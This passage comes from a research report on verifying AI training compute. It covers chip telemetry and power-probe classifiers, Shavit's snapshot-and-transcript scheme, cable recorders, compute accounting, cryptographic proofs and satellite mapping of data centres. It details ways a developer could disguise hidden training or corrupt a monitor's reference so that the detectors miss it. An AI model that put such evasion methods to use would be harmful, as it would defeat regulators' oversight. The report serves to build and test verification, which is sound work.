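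The contrast in power draw is stronger in a large cluster, because all the chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the computing phase at 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. In an example from *EasyRider* (2026), 50,000 chips draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. Such a cycle can show up on the public grid. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), the American utility Dominion recorded a swing that repeated every 2.5 seconds and at first mistook it for a stability problem.

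### Readings from the chip itself

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data is sent and received. Taking these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip, and they contain no code, training data or parameters.

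The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the H100, H200 and B200 found in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training.

The classifier looks for patterns over time because a snapshot would not be enough to recognise training. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 configurations of other work had a balance between calculation and memory traffic within the range for training. The classifier divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 measures for each, such as the average power, how regularly power rises and falls, and how quickly memory fills up. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests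 and votes on the answer.

The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time on runs that the researchers had held back. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to data from eight chip models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate each time.

They then ran five rounds in which they devised new disguises for training, tested them, and refitted the classifier with the new examples. After refitting, it recognised every disguise it had examples of. Unfamiliar disguises are a better test, since a real adversary would invent its own. When the classifier had no examples from a family of disguises, it detected 92.2 per cent of the training disguised that way, averaged over 20 families.

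In the last round, the adversary could study how the classifier worked, and its best disguise hid up to 94 per cent of training from the existing version. Even after the researchers had refitted the classifier using other disguises from that round, it detected only 43 per cent of training in the hardest family and 87 per cent in the other. When training ran on several chips at once, it detected at least 99.6 per cent, partly because communication between the chips made the training easier to recognise. This is encouraging because a large run needs thousands of chips, but the biggest setup in the experiment had eight.

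These results all assume that the readings are true. A customer who rents chips would find them hard to falsify, because the cloud company controls the machine. But a developer that owns its data centre controls the software that reports the readings, and could send a verifier false ones. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari call for readings that the owner can't alter, a signature that ties them to the chip, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that the tamper-resistant parts do not exist yet. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose timing and memory measurements as a fallback when neither the computer nor the chip is trustworthy. These measurements give only statistical signs of how much the chip is being used.

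An outside power meter can also catch activity that the chip's readings leave out. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 of their workloads on a desktop computer connected to a cheap smart plug. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, which showed up only in the plug's power readings.

### A probe on the power cables

Gargiulo and Kulp put the sensor outside the operator's control. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and fitted a classifier to examples of training, inference and other work. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on AI models that were not in those examples.

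*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same type of chip and probe but fitted the detector without any examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the current while the chip does it. The detector later raises an alarm if the current looks different from that recording.

Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings, measuring the current about 200,000 times a second. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on five-second windows of this work. This method builds many random trees that split the windows into smaller and smaller groups, and it counts a window as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. Kimpson used a second set of recordings to set the threshold for flagging a window, so that about 5 per cent of the windows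 in that set would exceed it. The monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows, so that a single odd window would not set it off.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

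The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came, and generated text for the remaining 28.5 minutes. The test day included no prompt reading, which is the declared work most like training. The language model had only 168 million parameters, about 1/2,400 as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Comparing the designs

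| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine chip readings, once a second | Supply current, about 10 million times a second | Supply current, about 200,000 times a second |
| Who controls the sensor | Whoever runs the machine | The verifier | The verifier |
| Examples of training needed | Yes | Yes | Only to test the monitor |
| Meaning of an alarm | The chip is training | The chip is training | The work differs from the declaration |
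| Hardware tested | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguise | 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra check | At least 99.9% |

The last row makes Kimpson's method look better than it is, because none of the disguises in that experiment had been adapted to the detector, and they did not include the type that had caused the most trouble in the other two studies. Kimpson also ran a classifier fitted to examples of training from the same test day, which also found all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms during the 28.5 minutes of inference, while the new monitor raised none, but the test was too short to show which is more reliable.

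The stronger argument for training a monitor only on permitted work is that the verifier does not have to anticipate every disguise. The drawback is that an alarm is weaker evidence of AI training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost continuously while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions and may have an innocent explanation.

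An outside probe also takes more effort to install and guard. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site. Developers may object, because other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design.

### An incomplete or corrupt reference

Kimpson's method depends on the reference, meaning the recordings that define permitted work and those that set the alarm threshold. If the inspectors forget to record some of the work the operator declared, the monitor raises false alarms, which are easy to notice. When the reference contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip sat idle.

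The monitor did worse when Kimpson left idle time out of the first set of recordings but included it in the second. It missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The detector had learned only text generation and scored idle time as very unusual, which raised the threshold so far that training no longer exceeded it.

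An operator could cause the same failure on purpose by running training while the inspectors make the recordings that set the monitor's threshold. When training made up about 5 per cent of those recordings, the monitor no longer detected the best-hidden run at all. It still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised training would not have revealed the failure. Kimpson therefore recommends testing the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

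Inspectors would also have to spread the recordings over several days and prevent the operator from training while they were made. Comparison with a short reference from one session flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days. Kimpson says that Baker and colleagues propose recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware, so that the operator couldn't tamper with it. But recordings from the verifier's chip would then have to match the current drawn by the operator's chip. Either way, a company that serves many models would need recordings of each kind of work, and probably new ones when its software changed. Kimpson did not test how much effort this would take.

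### False alarms on 100,000 chips

If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or three a second. If the 3.06 per cent error rate of Rahman and Tajdari's method applied to every window, the method would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the chips at any moment.

The true alarm rate for Kimpson's monitor is very uncertain because the estimate is based on a single alarm. The monitor raised no alarms during 28.5 minutes of declared inference, but that is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or 630,000 an hour across the site.

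Inspectors could filter out most false alarms by acting only when many chips raise alarms at the same time. Suppose a false alarm lasts 10 seconds and each chip has one every 8.8 hours. About 32 of the 100,000 chips would then be in false alarm at any moment. If the alarms were independent, that number would almost never exceed 100 by chance. To pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days, a developer would need about 3,200 H100s at the realistic speed assumed for Northmoor. A hidden run of that size would raise more than 100 alarms at once even if the monitor caught only a tenth of its chips at a time.

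Measuring for longer also helps. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate, the classifier would flag about 88 of them on a chip that was not training. On a chip training under the hardest disguise, where the classifier detected 43 per cent of windows, it would flag about 1,240. A verifier could easily tell the two chips apart after a day, provided that the errors were spread at random.

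Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, combined signals across chips and over time, using simulated data from one power meter for a whole data centre. The power use of chips that train together rises and falls in step, so their combined signal grows in proportion to their number, N. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only with √N. With 10,000 chips, the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 100 times that of a single chip. The detector looks for a regular cycle in five-minute windows and adds up the evidence over a day. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows, but the detector still caught 87 per cent of those runs within a day. The false-alarm rate was set at 0.1 per cent per day-long test, or about one false alarm every three years for one meter.

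These calculations work only if false alarms are mostly independent, and in a real data centre they might not be. If a software update changed how 5,000 chips served a model, a detector could flag all of them at once, just as it would if they had started training. The false alarm rate can also change from day to day. Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1 per cent of idle windows on one day and 9 per cent on the next.

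Some activity other than training also has a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts, large batches of inference and the chips' own power management. Conversely, equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand can hide training. *EasyRider* describes a design that protects the grid by turning a sudden 80 per cent drop in a rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. The verifier's meter would therefore have to sit between such equipment and the chips.

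Before relying on combined alarms, researchers would need to record thousands of chips serving many models through updates, breakdowns and busy periods, and count how often false alarms coincide. They would also need to test the rule for combining alarms against adversaries who know it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chip raises fewer than one false alarm a year, they would need about 26,000 chip-hours without a false alarm. A thousand chips could log these in just over a day, but a day's data from one site would reveal little about what makes false alarms coincide. Even one false alarm per chip per year would mean 274 a day at a site with 100,000 chips.

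### The compute of a run, and chips without sensors

Sensors on all of Northmoor's 20,000 chips would have recorded about 72 days of training in the quarter, while its declared run accounts for less than 12. The company would have to explain the difference, because the sensors could not show whether it had understated model A, concealed model B or run hundreds of small experiments. A pause in the signal does not necessarily mean that a run has ended, since Meta's training of Llama stopped about every three hours. At the usual utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, 72 days of training would use between 2.5 and 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. An investigator would need the developer's records to divide that total among runs.

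Measuring energy does not solve this, because the energy used per operation varies too much. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that it varied 25-fold with the number format and the data. In one test, a run hid extra operations equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than an honest run could have. They calculated a worst case of 116 per cent, possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work. If a verifier could repeat the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed and could make several other assumptions, the worst case would fall to about 6 per cent.

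These methods work only on chips that have sensors. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, they help to account for the use of known clusters (2.A) but can't rule out hidden ones (2.B). Electricity use may give clues about hidden clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a group of 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The group would usually stand out if it had its own electricity meter, but would not be directly detectable if it shared one with a much larger business. Parshall estimates that finding such groups would, in many scenarios, take roughly 30,000 site visits a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make.

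## Shavit's monitoring design and its successors: records that can be checked

To divide Northmoor's 72 days of training among runs, an inspector needs records that tie each chip's work to a particular run, and a way to catch false records. Shavit (2023) designed a system for both in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Other researchers have since changed where the records come from and who tests them, but kept the central idea that the developer commits to its records before it knows which ones will be tested.

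### Snapshots, transcripts and repeated training

The design relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Any change to a file gives a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. A developer can therefore hand over a hash without revealing the file's contents, but can't then alter the file unnoticed.

The system has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model's parameters that the chip holds in memory. The developer stores this snapshot, and the firmware records its hash where the developer can't change it.
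2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model from different points in the run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer produces a transcript that accounts for each snapshot, and the inspectors repeat a few segments of the training it describes.

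The snapshots have to come at random moments because a developer who knew the time could swap in harmless parameters just before.

To repeat a segment, the inspectors load one checkpoint, train it for k steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript. They accept the segment if

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

W(i+k) is the recorded checkpoint, W′(i+k) is the inspectors' result, and ε is a small allowance for rounding differences. The inspectors compute W′(i+k) on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors never see the data.

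Northmoor's declaration allows for less than 12 days of training, so a snapshot from day 20 of model A's training would contradict it. Snapshots of model B would have no transcript. A genuine transcript would also confirm the number of training tokens, which outsiders could not check for Meta's or DeepSeek's models.

### How many chips to inspect

If a hidden run uses a share p of the chips and inspectors examine s chips, the chance that they miss it is

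(1 − p)^s

With 100 inspections, inspectors would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of missing a run that uses 5 per cent of the chips. If the run used only 1 per cent of the chips, the chance of missing it would be about 37 per cent, and they would need about 300 inspections to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

The formula assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of chips, that the developer can't predict which chips they will choose, that every chip in the hidden run holds evidence, and that the inspectors always recognise it. Shavit's equation allows for chips that hold no evidence. If each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, about 5 per cent of chips will take none in a month, and the chances of missing the two runs then rise to about 0.8 per cent and 38 per cent.

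The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, but it determines how much a given share of them can do. One per cent of Northmoor's cluster is 200 H100s, which would need about four years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. One per cent of a million H100s could reach it in 29 days. For a run of fixed size, ten times as many chips therefore means about ten times as many inspections. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run:

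| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures assume that the hidden run lasts a year and that its chips work at full H100 speed. In practice chips run slower, so a cheat would need more of them and inspectors would find one of them sooner. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the listed size, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run does not show that the developer went over the limit. The developer could have stopped there. To catch every run above a threshold, inspectors have to set the target at half that threshold and examine about twice as many chips.

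Shavit also estimated the worldwide inspection workload, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The workload grows with the world's computing power, and the Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would alone add about 7 per cent.

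### False transcripts and exempt chips

The sampling works only if inspectors can recognise a false transcript, and Shavit left that problem unsolved. The method of repeating segments comes from research on proving who trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to defeat it. A developer hiding a run is harder to catch than the forgers the method was designed for, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run.

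As partial defences, Shavit suggests that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, and that developers could be required to start every run from random weights generated from a short seed. Without the second rule, Northmoor could present a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP as four separate runs of 7.5 × 10^24, each starting where the last one ended. DePue recovered such seeds from finished models, including DeepSeek's, which suggests that outsiders could sometimes check a run's starting point too.

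A developer could also be required to submit a hash of its settings and training data before training starts. This would prevent it from tailoring a false transcript to the snapshots that the chip takes later. The method does not work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the training data does not exist at the start.

The system would not cover all chips. Data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish this work from training. Until one exists, some chips would have to be exempt, and a cheat could use those for training. The classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 might reduce the number of exemptions. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features.

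### Recording the cables instead of the chips

Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage. Rival states also have to worry that the chip's manufacturer might have sabotaged it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

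Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues examine involve equipment in the data centre: security features in the chips, recorders on network cables, and sensors such as the power probes. The recorders need no new AI chips, so a verifier could add them to existing data centres.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, describes such a recorder. The recorder sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, hashes all the traffic that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data in case the verifier asks about it later. A fibre-optic splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the recorder sends out, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes. The recorder also overwrites unused fields in the traffic, where the operator could hide messages,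 and changes the timing of the data.

This recorder is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving unnoticed; it does not detect the training directly. A copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, and Northmoor would have to explain that much outgoing data. It could try to leak the model by radio or through the power lines instead. Cankaya thinks such leaks can realistically be held below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending the copy would take about 205 years.

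Northmoor could leave model B in the building and use it to answer customers, but those answers would fail the next check. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to a sealed facility inside the data centre. There, at least three separate computers repeat the declared work, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They release a verdict only if they all agree. If B produced an answer that Northmoor attributes to A, the recomputed answer will not match.

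The verifier could record training as it happens only by drawing the boundary around the whole training cluster or putting recorders on the cluster's internal network. Chips exchange so much data on that network that the recorders might only be able to sample it, and engineers are still studying whether sampling would work. The design is therefore more developed for inference than for the training runs that compute thresholds cover.

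### Why training is hard to repeat exactly

Chips round the result of every calculation, so the order of additions matters. When results are rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a training run, chips add up billions of numbers, often in whatever order they arrive, so the results of two runs with the same data and settings increasingly differ.

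Inspectors can allow for this drift, as Shavit does with ε, but the allowance also makes forgery somewhat easier. Alternatively, the developer can fix the order of the additions, which slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on eight H100s (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026). The slowdown can be much larger when developers split individual layers of a model across chips, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, because the available settings for a fixed order then cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent. The paper proposes new software to avoid this.

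For inference, Cankaya would record the order instead of imposing it. An inspector needs to know the chip model, the exact parameters, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment.

Even with perfect records, a mismatch would not prove cheating, because faulty chips can produce wrong numbers without warning. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a cheat could blame every failed check on the equipment, or a harmless fault could wreck a treaty.

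### Making the chip-hours add up

Repeating parts of A's training can confirm what Northmoor declared about A, but it can't show that the cluster did nothing else. Compute accounting turns that question into a sum:

chip-hours available = declared training + declared inference + other declared work + idle time + unexplained time

If the verifier can confirm every declared entry and the unexplained time is too short for a large run, there was no large hidden run on that cluster. Northmoor's 20,000 chips had 43.2 million chip-hours in the quarter. Suppose it declares that everything except A was inference, and that the time left after A and B really was inference:

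| Use | Declared (million chip-hours) | Actual (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Training A | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| Training B | 0 | 20.8 |
| Inference | 37.6 | 8.5 |
| Total | 43.2 | 43.2 |

The declared column adds up, so the verifier has to test the entries. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, 37.6 million chip-hours of inference should produce about 135 trillion tokens. The recorders on the cables would show only about 30 trillion. Northmoor could claim that its chips were unusually slow, but the verifier can rerun a random sample of requests to estimate how much chip time they needed.

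Northmoor might instead say that the missing hours went into small experiments. Shavit's system would require transcripts for these too, because a snapshot alone does not show how large a run was. To test a claim that chips were idle, the verifier could fill their memory with random data and immediately ask for parts of it back. A chip that was secretly holding a model would not have room for all the data. Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for a group of servers' working memory and hours for their solid-state drives. The test covers only the moment when it is run, so the verifier would have to run it without warning.

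The sum will never balance exactly, and the acceptable error depends on the size of the site. If 5 per cent of Northmoor's chip-hours were unexplained, an undeclared run could have used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5 per cent would be enough for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier there would have to account for about 97 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out a run above the threshold.

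Compute accounting is also less developed than the other parts of the system. Cankaya only outlines it and refers to others' then-unpublished work. Cankaya argues that totals alone would not be enough for an ambitious treaty, such as one banning certain uses of AI, and therefore wants evidence of every separate piece of work. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold could manage with less evidence.

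### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation produced a certain result without revealing its private inputs. A verifier could check the proof on its own computer and would not need a sealed facility for the developer's data.

The most advanced example so far covers inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company prove that a particular model wrote a particular answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Anthropic's performance figures. For a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion per token, proving an answer took about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and a verifier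 could check it in about 17 seconds.

Proving every answer would take far too much computation. But if the operator first committed to all its answers and then had to prove a random one in 10,000, the overhead would be about 0.7 per cent. This could confirm the inference entry in Northmoor's accounts. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs do not show how much compute went into training the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes the system as "intermediate progress".

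Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make a separate claim about training. In their design, the developer commits to the model's architecture, starting parameters and data before the run. During training, its chips hash intermediate results, while recorders on the cables between servers provide an independent record. An auditor then picks random steps, and the developer repeats them and proves that they match. A running total connects the steps:

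F(t) = F(t − 1) + F(step), where F(t) must not exceed the declared maximum

F(t) is the compute used up to step t. A developer that declared a maximum of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could not produce a valid proof for a run that used more.

Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2 to 10 per cent for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. The figures differ mainly because the newer design proves only a sample of the work and leaves the heavy calculation to ordinary chips. The lower estimate combines small tests with assumptions, and nobody has tested it on a large run. It also leaves out the overhead of splitting layers across chips.

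The riskiest part of the plan is the proof of the backward pass. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with even a million parameters. Earlier systems proved training steps for larger models, but they used arithmetic that only approximates what chips do, which is presumably why they don't count. A fundamental obstacle to the proof would force the researchers to redesign the protocol. The first version excludes reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and models divided into experts, such as DeepSeek-V3.

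### What developers stand to lose

A transcript contains the model, its training data and its training settings, which are nearly everything a rival would want. Inspectors who repeat inference may also handle customers' conversations. Under Shavit's design, the verifier receives hashes at first, and the raw material goes only into the trusted cluster. A developer that does not want inspectors in its building could remove the storage and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

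Cankaya's sealed facility stays inside the developer's data centre. It could be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole site. But one of its three computers belongs to the verifier and handles secret data, so Cankaya allows practically no leakage from it. A deliberate wrong answer from that computer could still leak one bit, because the three computers would disagree and the missing verdict could serve as a signal. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many errors to tolerate.

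Cryptographic proofs reduce this risk, although many existing systems reveal a model's architecture. The design for training would show an auditor only the model's number of layers and approximate size.

### What exists and how long the rest might take

| Part of the system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots on chips | A design, and some of the security features on some chips | Firmware that takes the snapshots, and protection that a state could trust |
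| Recorders on cables | Commercial recorders, and a university prototype that removes hidden messages | A tested device that rival states would both accept |
| Repeating inference | A proof of concept on a 4-billion-parameter model | Faster software and a sealed facility |
| Repeating training | Exact repetition on eight chips | The same on thousands of chips, and a reliable test for forged transcripts |
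| Proving inference | FlashProve | A lower cost |
| Proving training | Proofs of single fine-tuning steps in approximate arithmetic | A proof of ordinary training at a useful scale |

The recorders have the most optimistic timetables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya sets deployment by a verifier within weeks or months as a design requirement, not a forecast. For proofs of training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029, if work on their 13 open problems goes well.

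They estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to develop, which would mean 2032 to 2036. Those chips compete with their own proposal, so they had some reason to give a long estimate for the chips and a short one for the proofs. The slower timetable has some historical support. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The new designs need less mutual trust, but nobody has yet tested a complete system against a state determined to defeat it.

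A national regulator could start sooner, because it can punish a company that tampers with the equipment. Shavit suggests that developers begin by publishing hashes of their transcripts and helping other companies check them. The regulator could require those hashes at the start of training and later rerun a few segments of the training on the developer's own chips, under supervision. That would make it much harder for Northmoor to understate A's compute, though a skilled forger might still succeed.

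## Epoch AI's data-centre maps: finding large clusters from outside

Inspectors can repeat a developer's training or record its network traffic only in buildings they know about. If Northmoor trained model B in a second, undeclared building, somebody would have to find that building first. The best public evidence of how well outsiders can do this comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers map large AI data centres using satellite images and public documents. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites, most of them in the United States. Together they had enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 gigawatts.

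### From cooling equipment to chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers hear of most sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, and then look for them in satellite images. They find others by accident. While studying Meta's Prometheus site, for example, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. For some Amazon buildings in Mississippi they knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they had identified in Indiana.

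From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, so Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling units with large fans, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful for estimating size, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data centre.

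The researchers count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate

computing power supply = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and electrical equipment. The number of chips follows from the result:

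number of chips = computing power supply ÷ power per chip

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the servers and network. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, the researchers infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

Permits provide a separate check. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many operators install enough generators to run the whole site, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. In Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

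### Eight buildings in Abilene

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is one of the best documented. OpenAI uses it, Oracle owns the chips, and Crusoe developed it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers its development from the first land clearing in May 2024 to the eighth building in November 2026.

| Estimated date | Buildings in operation | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
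|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Completion date in a regulatory filing |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Finished exteriors in March, and a post by Oracle in April |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement on an earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Comparison with how long building 3 took |

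The first row shows how the researchers combine evidence. In September 2025 Crusoe announced that the first phase, which consisted of two buildings, was live. But the satellite image showed cars in neat rows beside building 1 and trucks and construction equipment still around building 2, so Epoch AI counted only building 1. Oracle had started delivering Nvidia racks in June, and the researchers judged that three months was long enough to install 50,000 chips. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, which gives roughly 127,000 H100-equivalents.

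Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building, including cooling. They included company statements and Epoch AI's own calculations from the chips and cooling units. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The dates are less certain. Oracle gave none for buildings 7 and 8, so Epoch AI assumed that building 8 would need another seven months from March, the time building 3 had taken from the same stage. Epoch AI's date for buildings 3 and 4 seems to have been too early. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were still not online in June, at least nine days after that date. If so, Epoch AI's figure for the site's computing power was twice the true one during that time.

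Abilene is also an easy case, because four of the five estimates rely partly on statements or filings by companies that were not trying to hide the site. A developer hiding a site would make no announcements, so the researchers would have to rely on the images alone.

### What the map misses

Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 its map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. This was up from 15 per cent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The remaining chips are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that there are many sites below 100 megawatts that it may have missed. Northmoor's 20,000 H100s would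 need about 28 megawatts, so its second building could easily be one of the sites it missed.

For a site on the map, the estimate of its computing power supply should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. In comparisons with better evidence, the cooling calculation gave between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. But the researchers had adjusted the calculation to fit those reference values, so it may be less accurate for new sites. The specifications of cooling products suggest it could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction.

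Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI at first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had misidentified the type of cooler. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Other groups might catch more of these errors if they could repeat the work, but Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies but does not publish it.

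### How much power a training run needs

Whether these gaps matter depends on how large a site has to be to train a model above a threshold. Epoch AI's list of clusters, reproduced in *Power & grid demand*, gives 143 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip with overheads. At 40 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak speed, a site with 100 megawatts can do the following:

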